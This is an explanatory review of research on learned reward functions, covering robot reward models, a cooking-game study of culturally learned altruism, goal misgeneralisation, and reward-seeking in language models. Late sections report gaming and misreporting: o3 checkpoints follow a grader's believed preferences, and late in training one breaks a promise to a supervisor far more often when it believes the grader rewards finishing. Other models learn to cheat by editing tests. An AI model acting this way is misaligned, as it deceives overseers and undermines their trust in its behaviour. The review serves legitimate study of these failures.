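Other researchers hope that enough varied data will make an explicit feature list unnecessary. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained the robot reward model that Luo and colleagues later examined. It starts from a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and learns from over a million trajectories of people and 21 types of robot. For a successful recording, it is trained to give a score that rises steadily from 0 to 1. It also learns to pick the better of two videos, which lets it use failed attempts that nobody has scored. Some training examples are successes played partly backwards, and others pair a video with the wrong instruction.

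The researchers tested Robometer on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, with six types of body, three of which were missing from its training data. They measured how well its scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts by subtracting the share of pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. Robometer achieved 0.64, compared with 0.50 for the best earlier model. If there were no ties, 82 percent of pairs would be in the right order, up from 75 percent. Training without comparisons or failed attempts reduced the result to 0.31.

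Training on Robometer's scores also raised a robot policy's success rate on a one-stage task from 20 percent to 85 percent, compared with 55 percent for the earlier reward model. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. Robometer performed well on average in new scenes, but it still confused the drawers in Luo and colleagues' test, even though its training included mismatched instructions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss rare failures and that it cannot detect properties such as grip or contact force until they become visible.

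Language-model reward models also vary in how well they handle unfamiliar data. *GRAM* (2025) compares a discriminative model, which gives an answer a score, with a generative one. The discriminative model was more accurate on 1,000 test examples from the dataset it had trained on, but the generative model did better on 3,000 examples from RewardBench. Someone choosing between them by accuracy on familiar data would therefore have picked the one that did worse on unfamiliar data. *GRAM* attributes this to a greater risk of overfitting in models that map an answer directly to a score.

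*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines a different distinction. An explicit reward model has a value head, so its score is $w\cdot h$. An implicit one has no separate score, and its reward comes from how much more likely training has made each answer. Suppose an explicit model takes one training step on a pair of answers with activities $h_+$ (preferred) and $h_-$ (rejected), and only $w$ changes. The reward of any other answer then changes by

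$$\Delta r=\eta\,c\;h\cdot(h_+-h_-),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $c$ is the probability that the model had given to the wrong choice. A reworded answer whose activity is close to $h_+$ therefore gains almost as much reward as the original, even if the two share few words. An implicit reward depends more on the particular tokens, so what it learns from one wording carries over less well to another. The paper uses this to explain why implicit models generalise worse, and its experiments support the explanation when the whole network is trained. The activity $h$ does much the same work here as a feature list, but nobody has named its entries.

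### Readable and unreadable rewards on the same test

Some experiments test readable and unreadable rewards on the same transfer task, but the rewards differ in more than readability. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared a rule-based reward with three from neural networks in new scenes. The rule-based reward and one based on a world model (a network that predicts what the robot will observe) both worked well. A reward based on embeddings did worse, and the reward from a network that had not trained on the new scenes did worst.

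After training on picking up a bell pepper and putting it on a plate, the robots had to do the same with garlic. In the examples shown, only the policy trained with the world model succeeded. The one trained with the rule-based reward sometimes failed to lower the gripper or put the garlic down. A reward can therefore be right in a new scene even if a policy trained on it fails there. The rules were handwritten, so this comparison provides little evidence about readable rewards that a robot has to learn.

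Comparisons between learned rewards do not show whether interpretable ones transfer better either. Kalra and Brown's tree and neural network learned from the same data, but both failed when the cart started near the edge of the track. GRACE's program and GAIL's network had different inputs, which could explain a difference in their results. Zhang and colleagues compared sparse features with ordinary reward models on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark that does not test transfer.

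A fairer test would give a weighted sum and a neural network the same inputs and demonstrations, then train new agents on each reward in tasks with new goals or objects. It would also need a feature that matters only in the new tasks. A hand-picked list of features has an unfair advantage if its designers already know what those tasks will require, as they did with the arm's 12 targets.

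## A study of altruism learned from a cooking game

Few studies both interpret a learned reward and test it on a new task. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) did both with a reward for helping, learned from people playing a cooking game. They argue that no single moral code suits every culture, so an AI system should learn the values of the community it works in by watching people there, much as a child does.

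### The kitchens and the players

The game was a simplified version of Overcooked, with two chefs in separate kitchens side by side. To make a soup, a chef puts three onions in a pot, fills a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. The onions are close to the stove in the left kitchen and much further away in the right one. The left chef can help by leaving an onion on a shared counter called the cooperation bridge, but this takes time the chef could spend making more soup.

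The players were 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each played three one-minute rounds against a bot they believed was another player. In rounds 1 and 3 they had the easy kitchen, and the bot called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed. In round 2 they had the hard kitchen, and a random half faced a bot that shared its onions while the rest faced one that never did.

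Earlier research had described Latino Americans as more inclined to put the group first, so the researchers expected them to share more. In round 1, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant ($p < 0.001$) but much smaller than the variation within each group, where the standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21. The test statistic implies that group membership accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between players.

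Gender complicates the comparison between the cultural groups, because men shared more than women in round 1 and made up about 48 percent of the Latino players but 22 percent of the White players. The paper's appendix describes the gender effect as double the difference between the groups. If the two effects add up, the imbalance would produce between a third and a half of the raw gap, depending on whether "double" refers to the gap after or before adjusting for gender. Oliveira and colleagues confirmed that the groups still differed significantly after controlling for gender, age and politics. But they describe no such adjustment to the data they learned the rewards from, so a reward labelled "Latino" probably also reflects the larger share of men.

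### From onions to a reward function

The researchers learned the rewards from round 1 only. They cut each recording into traces, each of which begins when a player picks up an onion and ends when the player puts it in their own pot or on the bridge. This gave 2,958 traces, of which 476 ended on the bridge. The researchers made four datasets from the traces. One contained the traces of Latino players and another contained those of White players. The other two served as reference points, one containing only traces in which players shared the onion and the other only traces in which they kept it.

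These counts are hard to reconcile with the averages above. Players put 2,482 onions in their own pots, enough for at most 827 soups, so they shared at least 0.58 onions per soup overall. Players who shared onions but delivered no soup might explain part of the discrepancy. The averages would fit the counts better if they were shares of all the onions players handled, since the 476 shared onions are 16 percent of the total of 2,958.

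The reward function takes 18 numbers as input:

- six coordinates, for the chef's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove
- four numbers for the direction the chef is facing
- four that mark the chef's place on the shortest path to the stove while carrying an onion
- four yes-or-no features, for whether there is an onion on the bridge, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the chef has an onion and whether the other chef has one

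A neural network with one hidden layer of 200 units and about 4,000 parameters turns these inputs into a single reward. Training follows the maximum entropy deep IRL method of Wulfmeier and colleagues, which raises the reward in states the players visited more often than the current policy does and lowers it in states they visited less often.

Oliveira and colleagues reported scaled values for three features. Onions in the pot had a high value for both groups, which makes sense because players needed them to score. An onion on the bridge and the other chef having an onion both had higher values in the reward learned from the Latino group than in the one learned from the White group. The table gives the values that the researchers later reused for the donation problem.

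| Data the reward came from | Other chef has an onion | Onions in own pot |
|---|---|---|
| Only onions that players kept | 0 | 1 |
| White players | 0.08 | 1 |
| Latino players | 0.27 | 1 |
| Only onions that players shared | 1 | 1 |

The values in the table may be positions on a scale that the researchers fitted after training. The two reference datasets, in the first and last rows, score exactly 0 and exactly 1, which a trained network would be unlikely to produce. On a fitted scale, 0.27 would mean that the reward learned from Latino players lies about a quarter of the way from the selfish reference to the altruistic one. It would not mean that Latino players value an onion for the other chef at 27 percent of their own, or that White players value one at 8 percent.

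### How readable the reward is

Oliveira and colleagues present this list of values as an advantage over "other methods based on deep learning and LLMs" (large language models). Designers can build in features that people understand, and administrators can check the values periodically as the system learns, or after something goes wrong. The inputs are easier to understand than pixels or tokens. To find out whether the reward responds to the other chef's onion, someone could switch that input on and off and watch the output.

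But the reward is itself a very small deep-learning model, so it has no single weight for each feature. Its hidden units use a function called ELU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns a negative number $x$ into $e^x - 1$. Suppose that giving the other chef an onion raises one unit's input by 1. The unit's output rises by 1 if the input was 0, but by only 0.23 if the chef's position had already lowered the input to −2. The effect of the same feature could therefore be more than four times as large in one part of the kitchen as in another.

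A single value such as 0.27 must therefore come from one chosen situation or from an average over several. Oliveira and colleagues do not say which, or how they scaled the result. Their code and data are public, so other researchers could work out how much the effect varies. The paper also reports only one reward function for each dataset. When Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez retrained their intensive-care reward several times, the extreme values were stable but the order of the middling ones changed. The cooking study's values of 0.08 and 0.27 are middling on its scale.

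The feature "other chef has an onion" is an indirect measure of sharing. A trace stops as soon as the shared onion reaches the bridge, before the other chef can pick it up, so during a trace the other chef can be holding an onion only if it fetched one from its own store or collected an earlier gift. "Onion on the bridge" is a more direct measure because the player's own action makes it true.

The study also does not test the comparison with language models. It contains no language model and no reward network trained on raw images of the game, so it cannot show that named inputs made the reward easier to understand or better at transferring. No one outside the team tried to predict an agent's behaviour from the feature values. The study's 18 named inputs and 4,000 parameters are much easier to inspect than a language model's billions of parameters, but this is more because the problem is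 small and the inputs are hand-made than because of inverse reinforcement learning.

### Six new kitchens

The first transfer test used the same game with six new kitchen layouts, which the researchers made by moving the player's starting position, the onion store and the counters. In three layouts, sharing an onion took fewer steps than cooking it. In two it took more, and in one it took about the same number. The researchers applied the rewards learned in the original kitchen without further training.

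They measured altruism with a sharing ratio,

$$\text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{average reward per step on the way to the bridge}}{\text{average reward per step on the way to the pot}},$$

after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1. In the original kitchen, the reward learned from shared onions had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino reward, the White reward and the one learned from onions that players kept. The Latino reward also had a higher ratio than the White one in all six new kitchens.

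The same two reward functions produced all six results, so six out of six is weaker evidence than it looks. If one of them rewards sharing more because of a quirk in training, that difference will probably appear in every kitchen. The ratio also describes the reward function, not how often an agent shares. According to the University of Washington's announcement of the study, the agent trained on Latino data gave away more onions, but the paper's numerical results for the kitchens are sharing ratios. Its appendix adds one example run for each group, in which the Latino agent shares an onion and the White agent cooks one.

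The position inputs are another reason to want more detail about the agents' behaviour. In the original kitchen, the onion store, the bridge and the stove never move, so a chef's position relative to one of them fixes its position relative to the other two. We therefore can't tell from the players' data which of the three mattered, but training must still divide the reward among them. The researchers used strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to spread the reward across inputs that vary together. When the onion store moves, these inputs no longer vary together, and a division that made no difference in the original kitchen can change where the reward is highest.

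Nobody played in the new kitchens, so the ratios can't be compared with human behaviour there. Perhaps Latino and White players would share equally where helping takes little effort and differ only where it takes a lot. The test shows that the order of the two rewards is stable across layouts, which is useful, but it does not show that either reward predicts what its group would do.

### Keep or donate

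The second test replaced cooking with money. An AI agent starts with 5 units of money and another agent with 2. The game lasts 100 steps and works as follows:

- At each step, the AI agent either keeps its balance or donates 1 unit.
- Each agent has expenses of 1 unit with probability 0.8 or 2 units with probability 0.2.
- Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, chosen at random, the AI agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units. The other agent receives 2 units at the same time.

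The AI agent therefore earns about 1.25 units per step on average and spends 1.2, so it has little to spare. The other agent earns about 0.25 and also has expenses of 1.2, so it will usually be broke without help.

None of the original features involves money, so the researchers treated onions as one example of a resource and matched the features by hand. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", worth 0.08 or 0.27, and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource", worth 1. Each new feature is true when that agent's balance is above zero. The researchers also added a penalty of 1 point whenever the AI agent's balance reaches zero. They then used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, to learn a policy for each reward over 100,000 practice games.

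Over 100 test games, the agent with the Latino value donated more often than the agent with the White value. The agents tended to donate when their own balance was high and the other agent had run out. The result held when the researchers doubled the length of the game and when they made the larger expense more or less likely.

The reward values help explain this behaviour. An AI agent loses 2 points on a step where it runs out of money, because it misses the 1 point for having money and receives a 1-point penalty. If it values the other agent having money at 0.27 points per step, the other agent must have money for between seven and eight steps to make up for that loss, compared with 25 steps at a value of 0.08. Both AI agents have a reason to donate money they are sure not to need, since a larger balance earns no extra reward, but the one with the lower value has to be much more careful.

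However, a simple argument shows that the test could hardly have come out the other way. For any policy, let $B$ be the expected discounted number of steps on which the other agent has money, and let $A$ be the return from everything else. An agent that gives the other's money a value of $w$ maximises $A + wB$. If policy 1 is best for $w_1$ and policy 2 is best for a larger value $w_2$, then

$$A_1 + w_1B_1 \ge A_2 + w_1B_2 \quad\text{and}\quad A_2 + w_2B_2 \ge A_1 + w_2B_1.$$

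Adding the two inequalities gives $(w_2 - w_1)(B_2 - B_1) \ge 0$, so $B_2$ is at least as large as $B_1$. If both agents have learned their best policies, an agent with a value of 0.27 will therefore keep the other agent supplied with money for at least as long as one with 0.08, and donating is the only way to do so. The experiment could have found no difference, so its result shows that the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 is large enough to affect behaviour in this game. It could have shown the White agent to be more generous only if Q-learning had failed.

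The donation problem used very little of the reward learned in the kitchen. The value of one's own resource was 1 for all four agents, the penalty was new, and the other inputs to the network were not used. Only one learned number differed between the groups, and it depended on how the researchers matched features between the two tasks. They compared "other agent has onion" with "onions in pot", although the natural counterpart, "agent has onion", was already an input. They could also have represented generosity by the value of an onion on the bridge. Each choice might have produced a different ratio between the value of the other agent's money and one's own.

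Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they made the match by hand and that hand-made features can introduce bias. They describe learning features that generalise across tasks as an important next step. Amin and colleagues' GIFT automates a similar step by using a language model to match new objects to old ones, though it also depends on the match being right.

The researchers suggest having Latino and White participants play the donation game themselves, which would settle most of these questions. If the participants' choices didn't match the AI's, they write, the AI would be "culturally misaligned". As a reason to expect a mismatch, they point out that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the experimenter presented it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If the framing of a single game can change how people play, a value learned from a cooking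 game may predict little about donations.

### Whether the number measures altruism

Even within the game, a high value on the other chef's onion does not necessarily mean that players cared about the other chef. They may have enjoyed responding to the call for help, or hoped for help in return. Oliveira and colleagues did not ask players about their motives, and they list this as a limitation.

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied when observers can separate such motives. In a game with two players, they write the reward that player 1 acts on as

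$$R_1 = r_1 + \lambda_1 r_2,$$

where $r_1$ is what the player wants for itself, $r_2$ is what the partner wants, and $\lambda_1$ is the player's altruism. A value of 0 means pure self-interest, and a negative value means that the player wants the partner to do badly. If observers see each player with only one partner, different combinations of altruism and private wishes can explain the same behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that seeing each player in two groups can determine $\lambda$ exactly and the private rewards up to a constant, if the groups change the game's dynamics in sufficiently different ways.

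They tested this in their own Overcooked-style kitchen with three simulated chefs, two of whom worked at a time. The chefs were slightly antisocial, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. The algorithm received 1,000 recorded runs, either all from one pair of chefs or divided among the three possible pairs. In the first two rows, random guessing would produce an error of 1.

| Quantity | Error from one pair | Error from three pairs |
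|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.076 | 0.008 |
| What each chef wants for itself | 0.225 | 0.016 |
| Value to a chef of working with the resulting AI partner | 0.330 | 0.025 |

With three pairs, the researchers could also build an AI partner with almost any chosen level of altruism, even though none of the chefs was altruistic. An earlier method that learned from one pair sometimes produced partners that became less helpful as their intended altruism rose, because it had inferred the other chef's goals incorrectly.

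In round 1 of Oliveira and colleagues' study, every player faced a bot with the same program. Their method has no separate term for altruism, so it cannot distinguish wanting the bot to do well from liking to put onions on the bridge. Partners who behaved differently from one another, including some who gained nothing from an extra onion, would help separate the two. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that players know one another's wishes, and they used simulated chefs, so real people's wishes would be harder to infer than these errors suggest.

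Sharing changed quickly in the later rounds. Players who received help in round 2 shared about twice as many onions per soup in round 3 as in round 1, while those who received none hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in round 1. One minute with a generous partner had about as large an effect as the cultural difference. This fits the researchers' view that people adopt the behaviour they see around them. However, a reward learned from round 1 describes how people begin with a stranger, and would be out of date two minutes later.

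### An earlier test across four countries

The idea of learning a separate reward for each culture is more than a decade old. Nouri, Georgila and Traum (2014), in *Culture-specific models of negotiation for virtual characters*, applied Abbeel and Ng's method to the Ultimatum Game. One player proposes how to divide 100 dollars, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The researchers used published results from the United States, Japan, Israel and the former Yugoslavia to simulate players from each country, then learned a reward for each country and role.

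The researchers wanted to know whether cultures differ in their goals or only in what people expect of one another. British and French drivers, for example, use different sides of the road but share the goal of avoiding collisions. If the players' goals were the same everywhere, a reward for one's own money should explain the offers in all four countries once the agent has learned how partners in each country respond. The learned rewards matched the human data better than a money-only reward in every country and for both roles. But the learned rewards had an advantage, because a reward with many adjustable weights usually fits data better than a reward with one.

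Nouri and colleagues also compared each country's model with the human data from the other countries, a check that is missing from the kitchen study. Most models fitted their own country best, with several exceptions. The model of American proposers fitted the Yugoslav data better than the American data. The Japanese model described Israeli proposers better than the Israeli model did, and the American model was the best match for responders in Israel and Yugoslavia. A reward labeled with a country's name therefore may not be the one that best describes that country's players. A similar check on the kitchen rewards would test whether the Latino reward predicts the choices of new Latino players better than the White reward does, and whether the White reward is the better predictor for new White players.

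The reward is a weighted sum, so each weight has a definite value, but it would still be hard to read because it pairs each of 33 listed features, such as "the proposer gets at least 40 dollars", with each of 11 possible offers. That makes 363 weights for the proposer, not counting further features for accumulated winnings.

### How far the researchers take their claims

Oliveira and colleagues call their results a proof of concept and acknowledge most of the limits. They studied two groups and one kind of behaviour, with a single obvious way to be generous. The stakes were low because players received 2 dollars regardless of how many soups they delivered. They note that this may have exaggerated the difference between the groups, and that real financial stakes might change it.

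*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) reports that the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff, a co-author of the study, also regards the work as only an initial proof of concept. The senior author, Rajesh Rao, is somewhat more ambitious in the University of Washington's announcement. He expects the approach to scale with more data and more variety, and suggests that a company could tune a model to a culture before deploying it there. The study offers little evidence for this. With more tasks, somebody would have to match old features to new ones many more times, and the experiments did not test whether a machine could do that.

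The researchers also warn that a system that learns from a community may learn its prejudices. They propose filtering what the system learns from and monitoring what it does. Readable features could help, but only if they include the relevant facts. None of the game's 18 inputs describes who the other chef is. If players had helped some kinds of people and ignored others, the learned reward would have averaged over the difference, and an administrator checking the feature values would have seen nothing wrong.

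## Whether a reward function shows what a trained agent pursues

Oliveira and colleagues inferred a reward from how people cooked, trained agents on part of it, and then observed how the agents gave away money. Their study involved an inferred reward, a training reward and a pursued goal. An inferred reward is a researcher's explanation of what a demonstrator did, and it can be wrong. A training reward is the function that scores an agent while it learns. A pursued goal is what the agent steers towards after training, including in new situations, and the training reward may not describe it.

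### When the reward is also the goal

An agent's reward function matches its goal when the agent uses the function to choose each action. Suppose the delivery robot plans each trip by scoring both routes with its weights. If an engineer raises the penalty for being near people from 0.5 to 1, the robot switches from the lobby to the corridor on its next trip. The forum discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* gives two more examples. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes several answers and a program returns the one that a reward model scores highest. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, looks ahead through possible moves and favours those with the best estimated chance of winning. The reward function shows what such systems aim at, although their predictions can still be wrong.

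For many agents, reinforcement learning produces a policy network that turns observations into actions. An engineer could then delete the reward function without changing any of the agent's actions. The reward shaped the policy only through the situations that came up in training.

### A correct reward and a wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of trained agents pursuing something other than what their reward function rewards. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is worth 10 points and everything else is worth 0. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in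 a random place. It still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The reward function was correct and very easy to read, but in every training level, going to the coin earned the same reward as going to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but scores badly because it competently pursues a different goal.

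They also looked inside the agent, which had a policy and a critic, a network that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. Across 950 images, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it reached the wall, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before it. The policy had learned to move right, whereas the critic assigned high value to the wall, so interpreting the critic correctly would still have given the wrong goal for the agent.

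In another game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, and the agent learned to collect keys as if they were the goal. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

To make "pursues" precise, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded trajectory $\tau$. Either the agent is seeking some reward $R$, or it is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the first explanation fits better, the probable goals follow from

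$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R),$$

where $\eta(R)$ is the probability of each candidate reward before anyone sees the behaviour. This is inverse reinforcement learning with the trained agent as the demonstrator. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.067 for a policy that got stuck. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

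More varied training largely solved the problem in CoinRun. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. Both remedies require someone to suspect that the coin's position matters. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to go for the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without any reward information from them.

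### Whether agents aim at reward itself

An agent might also learn to pursue the reward signal, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against assuming this by default. The essay is about methods that adjust a policy directly by trial and error, where reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The computations active at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. The robot did not earn the reward by planning to press the button, so training has not strengthened such plans.

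If the robot later works out that the button delivers reward, it still has no motive to press it. It even has a reason not to, because pressing the button would make it care less about rubbish. Selecting agents for high reward does not show that they pursue reward either, because the same selection favours agents that pursue anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as reaching the right-hand end of a level.

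In the forum discussion, the writer Gwern replies that a simple training method can produce an agent that pursues reward. Gwern first describes a network with no inputs that chooses between two levers. Only the left lever gives reward, and the network learns always to pull it. If the reward moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one, as Turner would expect. A second network has a memory and receives its past rewards as input. When the reward moves, this network fails perhaps five times and then switches levers without further training.

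The second network has in effect learned to calculate the odds of a swap. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80 percent of the time and the bad one 20 percent, and the odds of a swap start at 1 in 1,000. The lever that was good is four times as likely to fail after a swap as before one, so five failures in a row multiply the odds by $4^5 = 1{,}024$, making a swap about as likely as not.

Gwern's example shows that such training can produce a reward-pursuing agent. But Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing the task than complete the task without reward. Pulling a lever has no purpose apart from the payout, so the example cannot test that preference. Turner has since conceded that language models are a harder case. They are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning could strengthen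 thoughts about reward from the start.

### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities made OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reason more about how its tasks were graded or overseen. This reasoning is only weak evidence of what the model pursues, since a model can mention a grader and ignore it, or try to satisfy one without mentioning it.

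*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, measures reward-seeking through behaviour. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, and a version of o3 from late in training answered 4.

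A hint in the prompt is an unreliable test, because the model may recognise it as one. The researchers changed the model's beliefs through extra training instead:

1. They chose a pair of coding styles with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.
2. They generated about 4,600 documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards single quotation marks. They generated a similar number in which another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants double ones. None of the documents describes how AI models behave, so the model could not simply imitate them.
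3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared how often each used single quotation marks.

With $G$ for the grader, $D$ for the other party and $f$ for the style, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

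A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preferences when they conflict with another party's. Without that conflict, a model that pursues user approval might also adopt the grader's style, on the assumption that users like it too.

The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, perhaps because its training had worked least well.

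They then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training, none of which had received safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps for conflicts between other parties changed little. Redwood Research had trained two other models on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the tests. These models also became more sensitive to the grader. On one style, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the first model and from 2 to 15 in the second.

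The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool it needed for its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
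|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87 percent is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any documents, so the main change was that the model kept its promise once it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A developer who saw only the 9 percent might conclude that the model valued honesty.

These figures come from a single training run and mostly short tasks. They do not describe the released o3, which had safety training. They also do not show that the model is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The answer of 4 fits that definition, but the researchers picked the example by hand, and in the promise test the model could both finish the task and satisfy the grader.

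The gap also doesn't show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to avoid modification and so protect some other aim. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) makes the general point that very different motives can lead to the same highly rewarded behaviour.

### Means and ends

The same question arises when researchers call a person's inferred reward their "values". De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, objects that a single number for each outcome cannot show whether someone wants it for itself or as a means. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. An algorithm might infer that being vaccinated is rewarding, when she only wants to avoid the flu. He proposes to calculate the value of an outcome $o$ as

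$$V(o)=r(o)+\sum_i \text{Impact}(o,x_i),$$

where $r(o)$ is its value for its own sake and each impact is the difference that the person believes $o$ makes to the expected value of another outcome $x_i$.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination cuts her risk from 20 to 5 percent. Vaccination is then worth $-5-(-20)=15$ points to her, although the reward $r$ for vaccination itself is zero. If she learned that she was immune, vaccination would be worth nothing to her, but a robot that had stored its value as 15 points would still urge her to get vaccinated.

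Knowing a person's ends also helps predict preferences they have never demonstrated. For example, de Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because most people value their health.

His objection is too strong as a criticism of inverse reinforcement learning in general. The standard framework separates the reward in a state from the state's long-run value, and an algorithm given the flu risks could explain Miriam's choice by a reward for avoiding flu alone. But her choice also fits a reward for vaccination itself, because potential shaping can move reward from an end to the steps leading to it without changing behaviour, as it did on the chain. Observing what Miriam does when vaccination no longer reduces her risk would help to distinguish these explanations.

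Players in the cooking study wanted onions in their own pots only to make soup, but the researchers reused the value of those onions in the donation game as a reward for having money for its own sake.

De Font-Reaulx suggests representing values as a network of causes and effects, but he does not test an algorithm for learning one. Such an algorithm would also need information about what people believe. Someone who smokes and wrongly believes it is harmless might not want a robot to help them get cigarettes.

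### Measuring trade-offs from behaviour

Researchers can also infer a trained model's priorities directly from its choices, as they did when they inferred rewards from tuned language models. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, took their formula from psychology, where it describes how people balance honesty and kindness. The probability of saying $u$ when the truth is $s$ is

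$$P(u\mid s)\propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}]\big).$$

$U_{\text{inf}}$ is high if a listener would infer the truth, $U_{\text{soc}}$ if the listener would infer something pleasant, and $U_{\text{pre}}$ if the speaker would come across as intended. The number $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option, and $\phi$ describes the intended impression, from 0 (purely kind) to 1 (purely informative).

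The language models read short stories in which, for example, someone bakes a cake and asks an expert how it tasted. The story gives the expert's real opinion as a rating from one to five stars, and the model picks one of eight replies. In the original study, people who wanted to be both honest and kind about a bad cake tended to choose indirect replies such as "not amazing". People told to be informative had a $\phi$ of 0.49, compared with 0.37 for those told to be kind.

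In models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, a small amount of reasoning before answering raised $\phi$ by about 0.23, and more reasoning had no clear further effect. When prompted to make people feel good, the models made choices consistent with a high weight on seeming kind and little weight on either the truth or the listener's feelings. Murthy and colleagues suggest this pattern could be a sign of sycophancy, but they have not yet tested it on models trained to be sycophantic.

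The researchers also followed two smaller models, Qwen and Llama, through training on human or AI preferences. The models changed most in the first quarter of training. In one set of runs, both trained with the same reward model, ArmoRM, yet Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did and less to the impression it made. Reading ArmoRM's 19 scores would not have revealed that difference. However, the runs were short, and longer training might have narrowed the difference.

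The fitted weights describe the models' behaviour only roughly. On choices held back from the fitting, the formula's average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights. The formula also includes only three aims, which are information, kindness and self-presentation. If a model said "not amazing" because it expected a grader to approve, the weights would still describe that choice as some mixture of those three.
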